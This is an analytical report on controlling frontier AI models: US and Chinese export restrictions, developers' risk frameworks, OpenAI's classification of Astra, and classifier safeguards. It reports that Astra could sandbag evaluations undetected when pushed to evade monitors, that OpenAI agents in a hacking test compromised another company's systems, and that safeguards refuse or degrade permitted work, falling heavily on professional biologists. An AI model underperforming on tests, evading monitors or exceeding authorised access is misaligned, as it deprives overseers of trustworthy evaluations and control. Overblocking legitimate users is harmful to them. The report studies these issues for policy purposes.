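In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that the models would be diverted to military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, but he did not explain how they would use them. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed to persuade it. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, likewise said that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

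The best case for the order is that if officials needed a few weeks to protect government computers from a newly released model, they could not wait for a public rulemaking to define a class. The same reason would apply to any other model that posed the same danger, but Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable hacking abilities.

Anthropic argued that the reported weakness exposed no abilities unique to its new models. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all releases of leading models. The company had an obvious interest in the result, and it tested only the work described in the report, not everything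 a determined user might get from Fable. If its findings are correct, though, foreign intelligence services could still get that particular help from other models after Fable was withdrawn.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that export controls normally target defined end uses, such as developing a weapon, while this order suspended whole models for every foreign national. It recommends that the Commerce Department publish criteria for restricting a released model and that Congress then write them into law.

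The lack of criteria also made it harder to rule out political motives. In February 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. If officials had applied a published test to several developers' models, they could have cited the results to defend the order.

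In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that CAISI did this kind of assessment. Other departments had not reviewed the decision, and Kessler said that is-informed letters did not require such a review. Skipping it makes the letters quicker to issue, but the State, Defense and Energy Departments lose a chance to question the evidence.

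### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that this did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

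OpenAI nevertheless limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials, at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as evidence that the government was not singling out Anthropic. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. No published rule required OpenAI to get a licence, but it had seen what could happen to a developer that refused a request.

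When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries most that officials could secretly favour political allies or punish a company they dislike. "Licensing" fairly describes the effect on OpenAI, although a developer that ignores a request breaks no published rule until it receives a letter.

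Under a formal licensing system, developers would know which models need approval. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, the think tank's Adam Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. The framework may define a class of capability, but outsiders can't check whether the class is precise or whether officials apply it consistently.

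The Ninth Circuit objected to similar discretion over encryption licences in the withdrawn Bernstein opinion. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. In September, Protect Democracy, a US advocacy group, sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

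## China's 2026 draft list of AI technologies

Lutnick named two products in his letter but did not define a class. In October 2026, China instead proposed 23 entries for AI technologies. Some set numerical thresholds for general-purpose models and for agents (AI systems that use tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks). The United States had tried describing AI software in technical terms as early as 2020, but only for programs that perform a single task.

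### A US entry for satellite-image software

On 6 January 2020, BIS created ECCN 0D521 for software that teaches a neural network to recognise objects in satellite images and similar data. The entry covered only software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used for images. The software also had to do all of the following:

1. give users a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, and examples of other things
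2. adjust the examples of the object to a common scale, colour and rotation
3. train the network on both sets of examples
4. use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

Exports to every country except Canada needed a licence.

BIS could be this exact because it was describing one way of doing one job. An examiner could open the program and look for each function. The entry also does well on the separation test, since a company can easily make image software that lacks one of the four functions. But that made the entry easy to avoid, because a developer could leave out the rotation step. A general-purpose model that finds vehicles in a satellite photograph on request needs neither the marking interface nor the training step, so its user may get much the same result from software outside the entry.

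The entry belonged to the 0Y521 holding category, where an entry expires after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. BIS extended 0D521 twice, the second time until 6 January 2023. After that date, the software would become EAR99 by default.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Twenty-three concern AI, in four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 concern solar power and biomedicine.

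The catalogue has two tiers, prohibited and restricted. Companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances but can apply for a licence to export restricted ones, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the 2025 version. The draft prohibits the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restricts the other 26. The prohibited ones include AI-driven generation of malicious code, large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve key infrastructure, defence or core government work, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports.

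One duty already applies. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign entity take control of its owner. This includes exports that were already under way. Exporters give details of themselves, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list, much as US companies classify their own encryption products, but they must register before the export rather than report it afterwards. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by issuing a notice.

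The condition on changes of control would cover a deal like Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a company that had developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. In April 2026, Chinese officials ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus announced that it would remain independent.

There is little evidence yet of how registration works in practice. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported a week after the announcement that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and then gone ahead with open-source releases and licensing abroad. But registration involves no decision on a licence, and officials could still refuse similar exports once the catalogue takes effect.

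Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries appear not to have published a final version by early December. The last broad revision took about a year, from a draft in late 2022 to the final version on 21 December 2023, according to *因时而变*, a law firm's review by Duan, Lu and colleagues (段, 鲁, 2024). If this revision takes as long, companies will be registering exports under the draft's thresholds until late 2027.

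### Thresholds for models and agents

The technical details are in an annex to the announcement. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Wind Window, reports that a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights)
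- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Rong applies the conditions to several Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. However, the draft exempts technology that is already public, and all of these models except ERNIE 5.0 have an open version. On this reading, the thresholds cover all four models, but the draft would restrict only ERNIE 5.0's technology and anything the other developers have kept private.

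Separate entries depend on training data. A company would need a licence to export a model trained on "important data" and could not export one trained on "core data". Both terms come from China's data security law. Core data is the more sensitive category and bears on matters such as national security and the basis of the economy. Yuyuan Tantian stresses that these entries apply to models of any size. They protect the data, which a model may partly memorise, but do little to limit dangerous abilities. They would prohibit the export of a model trained on core data even if it could only predict electricity demand, but would not affect a model that learned to write exploits from public websites. An examiner also can't tell from the weights which data the developer used.

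For agents, Rong describes three technologies, any of which would be enough to require a licence:

- **Planning:** The agent can divide a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing it and at least 90% success on the steps.
- **Cooperation:** At least 60 agents can work together at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with at least 85% consistency.
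- **Tools:** The agent supports at least 200 third-party tools, chooses the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when it has to combine three or more.

These entries come closer than any earlier control to this report's definition of a capability, since they give a kind of task, a success rate and, in one case, the tools. But the rates measure success on parts of a job, not the whole job. Suppose an agent completes each step of a 20-step task 90% of the time, the steps are independent, and all of them must succeed. It finishes the task only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. A second agent that can't plan more than 19 steps but completes each one 99% of the time finishes a 19-step task 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%, of the time. Only the first agent meets the planning condition, although the second is far more useful.

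The number of steps also depends on who counts them. Opening a spreadsheet, copying a column and pasting it into a letter could count as three steps or one.

### Classifying one office agent

Suppose a company in Hangzhou sells an agent for office work. When asked to organise a conference, it compares venues, books rooms, writes invitations and updates the accounts. The agent runs on the company's own unpublished general-purpose model. The model has 900 billion parameters, uses 60 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. Its training took about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, by the rule of thumb for training runs. The table applies the reported conditions to this agent.

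| Condition | The office agent | Met? | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ training operations | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | No | Much more training |
| 2 trillion parameters | 900 billion | No | A larger model |
| Global top ten | 12th | No | Rivals' models, or another ranking |
| Important or core data | None used | No | Other training data, or a new official view of the same data |
| Planning | 25 steps, 84% accuracy, 92% success | Yes | The software that checks each step |
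| Cooperation | At most 40 agents at once | No | A setting, and the number of chips |
| Tools | 150 tools, 92% correct choices, 91% success in combining them | No | Fifty more tools |
| Mainly for sensitive state uses | Sold to retailers | No | The customers |

The company needs a licence to export the agent's technology because of the planning condition alone. That result depends on the software around the model. Suppose the model completes a step 86% of the time at the first attempt. The software checks each step, notices half of the failures and has the model try again. The success rate then rises to

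0.86 + 0.14 × 0.5 × 0.86 ≈ 0.92

or 92%. Without the checking software, the same model would miss the 90% condition, and the agent would meet none of the conditions in the table.

Whether software meets the cooperation condition depends partly on a limit in a settings file, which a foreign customer with a copy of the software could raise from 40 agents to 60. It also depends on the hardware, because on a computer that can run only 20 agents at a time, 60 agents would have to take turns and might need three times as long as one agent, which is too slow to meet the condition. The same software could meet it on a larger computer.

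Extra software can also compensate for a model that chooses tools badly. Suppose a model picks the right tool out of 200 only 82% of the time, and a simple search program first narrows the choice to ten. If the shortlist includes the right tool 97% of the time, and the model then picks it 95% of the time, the overall rate is about 92%. The test result also depends on which tools are included, because an agent will confuse 200 similar booking sites more often than 200 unrelated programs.

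An examiner could test the agent as the company ships it, with fixed tools, hardware and settings. That would give a repeatable result, but only for that version. To find out what a buyer could do with the technology, the examiner would have to try the improvements a buyer is likely to make, such as adding tools and retries. Someone would have to decide how much effort to put into these improvements, since a low score might mean only that the examiner stopped early.

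Whether a model meets the ranking condition can change without any action by the company or its customers. The Hangzhou company's model is 12th in the world. Anthropic temporarily withdrew two leading models in June 2026, and two such withdrawals could lift the Hangzhou model to tenth place and into the restricted tier. It could leave the tier when rivals released better models, even though it would be as capable as before. The many public rankings also disagree, so a company can't apply this condition until officials choose one.

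The last row determines which of the two tiers applies. Because the agent already meets a performance condition, it would move from the restricted tier to the prohibited one if the company adapted it mainly for running the national power grid or for defence work. Yuyuan Tantian presents it as a principle of the draft that where a technology is used, and for whom, determines how strictly China controls it. The use isn't visible in the software, and neither is the intended purpose in the EU's AI Act. The aim is probably to keep foreigners from learning how China's sensitive systems work, since an agent for the power grid may be no better at planning than one for conferences.

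The company might also be able to export the parts separately. Its model meets none of the conditions for large models, so a foreign customer could receive it without a licence and add a published agent program such as OpenClaw. If that program checks and retries steps about as well as the company's own, the customer would have an agent that meets the planning condition. Officials could prevent this by testing every exported model with the best published agent software, but then many models well below the thresholds for large models would need licences.

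### Malicious code and the search for flaws

The draft puts AI-driven "generation and mutation" of malicious code in the prohibited tier and AI-assisted vulnerability discovery in the restricted tier. Mutation means rewriting a harmful program so that security software no longer recognises it. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) explains in its published answers on the draft that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it could be especially harmful if non-state groups had it.

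Attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques, as the Wassenaar members found. Under the draft list, whether a technology counts as attack or defence determines whether a company can apply for a licence to export it or can't export it at all.

Suppose a Shenzhen security company develops a tool that looks for flaws in a client's network and writes an exploit to prove each one. The tool then rewrites the exploit several times to see whether the client's antivirus program detects it. Looking for flaws is vulnerability discovery. Rewriting the exploit is hard to distinguish from mutating malicious code, even though the client has asked for it. The company could remove the rewriting function and apply for a licence to export the rest. But if the tool uses a general-purpose model, the buyer might ask the model to rewrite the exploit.

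An existing Chinese product shows that the two activities can be closely linked. Huanqiu's *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例* (环球网, 2026) describes a system from the security company 360 as an AI system for "attack and defence". The World Internet Conference, held in China, selected it in 2026 as a model case for finding flaws on a large scale in basic software, AI products and open-source projects. To export the technology, 360 would seem to need a licence for the flaw-finding part. Whether the rest fell into the prohibited tier would depend on what the attack functions produce, regardless of the praise the system has received for helping defenders.

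The names of the two entries suggest that they may also differ in how much human involvement they cover. AI "drives" the production of malicious code but "assists" the discovery of flaws, and in one passage the ministry refers to malicious code that AI drives "autonomously". Read literally, this wording could exclude a malware generator that needs a person to approve each version. It could also exclude systems that find flaws with no human help, which are more worrying than the assistants the restricted entry names. Officials may not intend such a literal reading, but exporters need to know whether they do, because they have to classify their own technology.

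The prohibited entry is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Many models that write ordinary programs can also write harmful ones if a user gets past their safeguards. If the entry covered all of them, China would have to forbid the export of most coding models, but the ministry says that the great majority of AI technologies will remain free to export. The entry therefore presumably covers technology developed to produce malicious code. A general-purpose model that does this equally well would then fall outside the entry, as it would under the US wording "specially designed".

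### Game-playing systems

The draft has a further entry for agents that make strategic decisions in real time. Rong places it among controls on military technology. A system must meet all of these conditions:

- it looks at least 20 steps ahead or runs at least 10 agents at once
- it makes complex decisions within 200 milliseconds and controls at least 10 units
- it beats 90% of humans on a standard game benchmark.

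The office agent would not meet the second condition, because it takes several seconds to make a decision. Some game-playing systems may meet all three. Rong names systems from NetEase, Tencent and Inspir.ai (启元世界) that play *Honor of Kings* or *StarCraft II*, and ranks them above 99% of top professional players. The games could still be sold abroad, but the companies might need a licence to export the decision-making technology.

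Games are a reasonable proxy for one part of military command, since a *StarCraft II* player has to direct dozens of units at once with incomplete information about the enemy. Games also have clear results, so an examiner can measure a system's skill at them more reliably than an office agent's skill at planning. But winning a game doesn't show that a system could direct real drones. The buyer would have to retrain it on a realistic simulation, and could reuse mainly the training method and the software that makes fast decisions.

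Small differences between games could also determine whether a system falls within the entry. In *Honor of Kings*, each player on a five-person team controls one hero, so a system that plays for a whole team controls five units, half the required number. A system that plays *StarCraft II* easily controls more than ten. The *Honor of Kings* system could fall outside the entry even if it were better at strategy.

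A developer could also slow its system down. If the system takes 50 milliseconds to decide, adding a 160-millisecond pause brings the total to 210 milliseconds, just outside the limit, and the system would probably still beat most people. Nvidia similarly reduced the speed of the A800's connection, but a pause in software is much easier to reverse. A buyer with the source code could delete it in minutes.

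It is also unclear which humans the benchmark compares systems against. Beating 90% of everyone who has tried a game is far easier than beating 90% of its professionals. Rong's examples would pass either way, but weaker systems might pass only if the comparison includes everyone who has tried the game.

### Interface access and local deployment

The ministry's central test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model abroad is an export because the technology itself moves. The controls do not cover use through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which connects the customer's own software to the model, because the customer receives only the model's answers. The US order on Fable and Mythos, in contrast, also covered foreign users' access.

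Suppose a bank in Brazil wants to use an unpublished Chinese model with 2.2 trillion parameters. The bank has three options under the draft:

1. It can send requests to servers in China, which needs no licence.
2. It can use the model on cloud servers that the developer itself runs in Brazil. This is an export, but the developer may qualify for an automatic licence because it keeps control of the model.
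3. It can install the model in its own data centre, for which the developer would need an ordinary licence.

On the first day, the bank's staff can ask the model the same questions under all three. If the model would help them find a flaw in a rival's payment system, it would do so equally well whether it ran on a server in Hangzhou or one at the bank. The excluded outcome is about as likely in each case, so the licence requirement doesn't help the draft pass the limitation test.

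A bank that holds the weights could later alter the model or pass on a copy, while a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still close the bank's account. The draft therefore preserves the developer's ability to restrict users but does not require any particular restrictions. It also does not stop a foreign rival from distilling the model through the interface.

Commercial reasons probably explain part of this choice. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the choice could let developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while officials gain more oversight of technology transfers. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about the stricter option of restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

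The ministry's test does not explain why the draft also exempts "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device, such as a phone, even though the model's weights then leave China. Officials may assume that models small enough for a phone are too weak to matter. That assumption becomes less safe over time as distillation makes small models more capable.

It is easier to get permission to publish a model than to install it for one customer. Companies that want to release AI technology as open source can get an automatic licence, which lets them export almost as soon as they report, and technology that is already public needs no licence. If officials refused to let the developer install the model in the Brazilian bank, the developer might still be able to publish the weights for everyone, including the bank. A model in the prohibited tier presumably could not be released this way. The US entry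 for model weights had the same gap. Few companies would give away a valuable model to supply one customer, but several leading Chinese developers publish their models anyway.

### The ministry's case for the list

The ministry defends the list as precise, because most entries give technical figures and the list does not cover products made with the listed technologies. It also says that the automatic licences make the treatment of low-risk exports predictable. It promises to adjust the list as technology develops, removing items that are no longer advanced.

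Exporters can do more with these numbers than Anthropic could with the June letter, because a developer can compare its model with 10²⁶ operations or 2 trillion parameters before paying for legal advice. Yuyuan Tantian argues that objective, measurable conditions also make independent verification possible, and contrasts them with US controls that depend on the destination country. This fairly describes the parameter count, but it fits the agent conditions less well, since two honest examiners could use different tools and tasks and reach opposite results. For entries that depend on sensitive data or sensitive uses, a verifier would need the developer's records more than its model.

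China has adjusted the catalogue before. Duan and colleagues report that the 2023 revision deleted 34 entries, added 4 and changed 37, which reduced the total from 164 to 134. Officials also narrowed or clarified some proposed entries on new technologies after companies commented. For the 2026 draft, they consulted companies before publishing it, and according to Yuyuan Tantian they repeatedly revised the technical conditions for AI over several months to keep up with the industry.

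But a threshold based on the current abilities of agents could be outdated within a year. If developers connect their products to twice as many tools each year, an agent with 100 tools when officials write the draft would have 200 when they finalize it a year later. Officials would then have to raise the number or license ordinary office software. US officials faced the same choice with desktop computers.

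The top-ten condition avoids that problem because it needs no amendment as models improve, but it does not set a fixed level of ability. If only two models in the world could design a dangerous pathogen, the condition would also cover eight that could not, and if thirty could, it would miss twenty. The condition is better suited to protecting China's technical lead, which depends on how its models compare with others, than to preventing misuse, which depends on what a model can help someone do.

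## Developers' risk categories and restricted versions of one model

China's draft thresholds determine whether a technology may leave the country. Leading AI developers have written their own thresholds, which determine what safeguards a model needs before customers can use it. Anthropic also offers the same model in two versions that allow different users to do different tasks. This is the closest existing case to a declared scope.

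### The dangers each framework names

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers capabilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each category of capability has two levels. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing such harm easier, and it needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create new ways of causing it, and needs safeguards during development.

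Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve a similar purpose. So does the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk.

| Document | Dangers named | Changes since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves AI | Dropped persuasion; moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research |
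| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, and an earlier promise to pause |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that undermine human control | Added harmful manipulation |
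| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; loss of control | New in 2025 |

(A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developer did not intend.)

Developers' lists of risks differ. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through other rules, such as limits on using its products for political campaigns. Within six months, the EU code and Google DeepMind had both listed manipulation as a severe danger. Hacking is on every list except Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company assesses hacking under a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI also has a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers California's law and the EU code and may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness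 Framework. A model can therefore be in a dangerous class under one of a company's documents but not under another.

None of these documents tries to divide all capabilities into separate classes. Translation, bookkeeping and most programming belong to no category, and many harmful tasks, such as fraud, are left to the companies' ordinary usage policies. The categories also overlap. Anthropic expects that a model able to automate AI research could make all its other listed threats develop very quickly, so a model that crossed that threshold might soon cross the rest. Another Anthropic threshold applies to systems that organisations rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets, so the same model could be below it when used in a shop and above it when used in an AI laboratory.

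### Thresholds in words

Most of the thresholds describe what a model would let somebody do. Anthropic's first threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Its second concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model meets this second threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

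The threshold for automated research is more numerical. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. If a normal year's progress equals the gain from a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the rate means a yearly gain equal to that from an 81-fold increase, because two years' progress would happen in one.

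These descriptions are closer to the outcomes people fear than a count of training operations is, but an examiner can't tell from a test score alone whether a model fits one. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its earlier policies attached a fixed set of protections, called an AI Safety Level, to each threshold. Its current policy instead calls for a strong argument that the model is safe, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what a good argument is. The EU code also leaves it to developers to define the levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, points out that OpenAI's framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves. Readers have to look for them in system cards, the reports on testing and risks that developers publish with their models.

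### How OpenAI classified Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether a model in development, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry out the whole attack.

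On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. It had a few days of test results and some expert assessments. Without waiting for a firmer answer, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent. OpenAI was treating an uncertain result much like a positive one. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, the company would have lost some weeks of work, whereas waiting could have left a model with Critical abilities running under weaker controls.

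On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the final decision and the evidence for it:

1. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. The score was hard to interpret because the model might have seen some of the answers in training.
2. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 severe flaws in V8, Chrome's program engine, that had become public more recently. Astra managed to run code of its choice much more often than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
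3. Experts directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped from the browser and ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, but the decision required judgement. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, while the published examples concern a browser, its engine and an operating system. OpenAI did not publish a score below which Astra would have stayed at the High level, and another examiner might have kept it there on the same evidence. OpenAI chose the more cautious class, which was also more expensive for the company.

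Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one. A working attack on a hardened browser proves that the model can make one, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers chose poor tools or gave up too soon. The model might also fail deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. OpenAI had not found Astra doing this of its own accord, but a low score from a model with this ability would be weak evidence that it belongs in a lower class.

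OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, although the model had reached the Critical level. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judged that it had them, though it had worked out many of them only that summer. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. The 2025 critique had noted that the framework did not yet specify a response to Critical capabilities, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework.

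That same week, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor but still below the company's threshold for new biological weapons. It had tested the model with expert attempts to misuse it, automated tests, and an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI specialists. Mythos 5.1 also had the strongest hacking abilities of any model Anthropic had released, yet the company placed it in the lower risk category of its compliance framework. Each company wrote its own categories and ran its own tests, so OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "lower" do not show which model is better at hacking.

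### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are still one underlying model, and Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes, and approval relaxes the safeguards for their field.

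The table applies the boundaries Anthropic describes for version 5.1, the September release, to four requests. It is based on the assumption that approval in one field leaves the safeguards for the other in place, as Anthropic says of its life sciences programme.

| Request | Fable | Mythos, approved for security | Mythos, approved for life sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a blood test | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
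| Find a flaw in a program's source code | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write an exploit for the flaw | Restricted | Allowed | Restricted |
| Plan an experiment in virology | Restricted | Restricted | Allowed |

These are scopes in nearly the sense defined at the start, and they can be changed. Until September, Fable's safeguards also restricted the search for flaws, as the government in the three-request example wanted. Anthropic then opened that class to everyone but kept exploits restricted. Fable can now help the programmer with the crashing program, whose bug may be a security flaw, but it can also help attackers with a useful first step. Suppose that Fable finds a flaw 80% of the time and that an attacker can then write the exploit 50% of the time with a different model. The attacker succeeds 40% of the time without asking Fable for anything outside its scope.

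Fable 5.1 also restricts penetration testing and the search for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that companies usually sell. Treating compiled programs differently from source code may work as a rough check on ownership, since a company's own programmers have the source code and outsiders often don't. This check works badly for open-source software, because anyone can read its source code.

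Fable usually passes a restricted request to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models rather than refusing it. The Opus model answers under its own safeguards, so the user loses only the difference between Fable's help and Opus's. Whether this restriction meets a ceiling on dangerous tasks depends on how capable Opus is, and each new Opus model raises the level of help a restricted user can get.

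The arrangement also measurably reduces performance on permitted work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Because both versions use the same underlying model, the safeguards probably account for most of the gap. Some ordinary programming tasks evidently look enough like hacking to trigger them.

### Classifiers, vetting and monitoring

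The main safeguards are classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what passes between the user and the model. A request goes through several stages:

1. An input classifier reads the request. If it recognises a restricted task, the system sends the request to Opus.
2. Otherwise the main model starts to answer, and an output classifier checks the answer. This can catch an innocent-looking question with a dangerous answer.
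3. Other systems, and sometimes people, look through stored conversations for patterns that a single exchange would not show.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company trains such a classifier. Its staff write a "constitution", a set of rules with examples of what to allow and what to restrict. They produce training data from the rules, train the classifier on it, and check the results. They also set the boundary to catch some requests that are very likely harmless. This safety margin makes it harder to disguise a dangerous request as a slightly different harmless one, but it disadvantages people whose honest questions fall inside it.

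OpenAI combines refusal training with classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activity as well as the text. For accounts that seem risky, it has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests, and it lets the monitoring systems consider several conversations together. This makes it easier to notice a user who splits an exploit into ten harmless-looking questions, if the user keeps to one account.

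Monitoring requires the developer to keep records, which many businesses dislike. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that, at launch, Anthropic kept all Fable traffic for 30 days. For large customers, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that stores the records on the customer's own cloud servers and normally leaves any human review to the customer. This protects trade secrets, but if a company's own staff misused the model, the company would have a conflict of interest in reviewing the evidence.

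Developers vet applicants before any of this, much as exporters check buyers. They can establish who the applicants are, where they work and why they want access. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government on adding others, including foreign ones. But approving a laboratory also means approving its future requests without seeing them.

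OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, is similar, but its users get a version of Astra with different restrictions under the same name. When Astra came out, a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else gets the default restrictions, except users OpenAI considers high-risk, who get tighter ones. The published results on the V8 flaws came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so they show what an approved defender could do, not an ordinary customer.

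OpenAI's safeguards also have to restrain the model itself. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra therefore has a second set of monitors that look for unauthorised actions and can stop a task. A list of permitted users would not help here, because the agents in the test had no malicious user.

### A million requests

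As with controlled technical answers, harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose that 10 of a million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It then flags

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 harmful requests

0.005 × 999,990 ≈ 5,000 harmless requests

or about 526 harmless requests for every harmful one. If the developer improved the filter until it made 85% fewer false alarms, there would still be about 79.

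If a flag only sends a question to a slightly weaker model, 5,000 false flags in a million requests matter little to many users, and stopping nine dangerous requests justifies them. But the false flags may fall mostly on one group. Suppose that professional biologists send 10,000 of the million requests and receive 4,000 of the false flags. The filter then wrongly flags 40% of their requests and about 0.1% of everybody else's.

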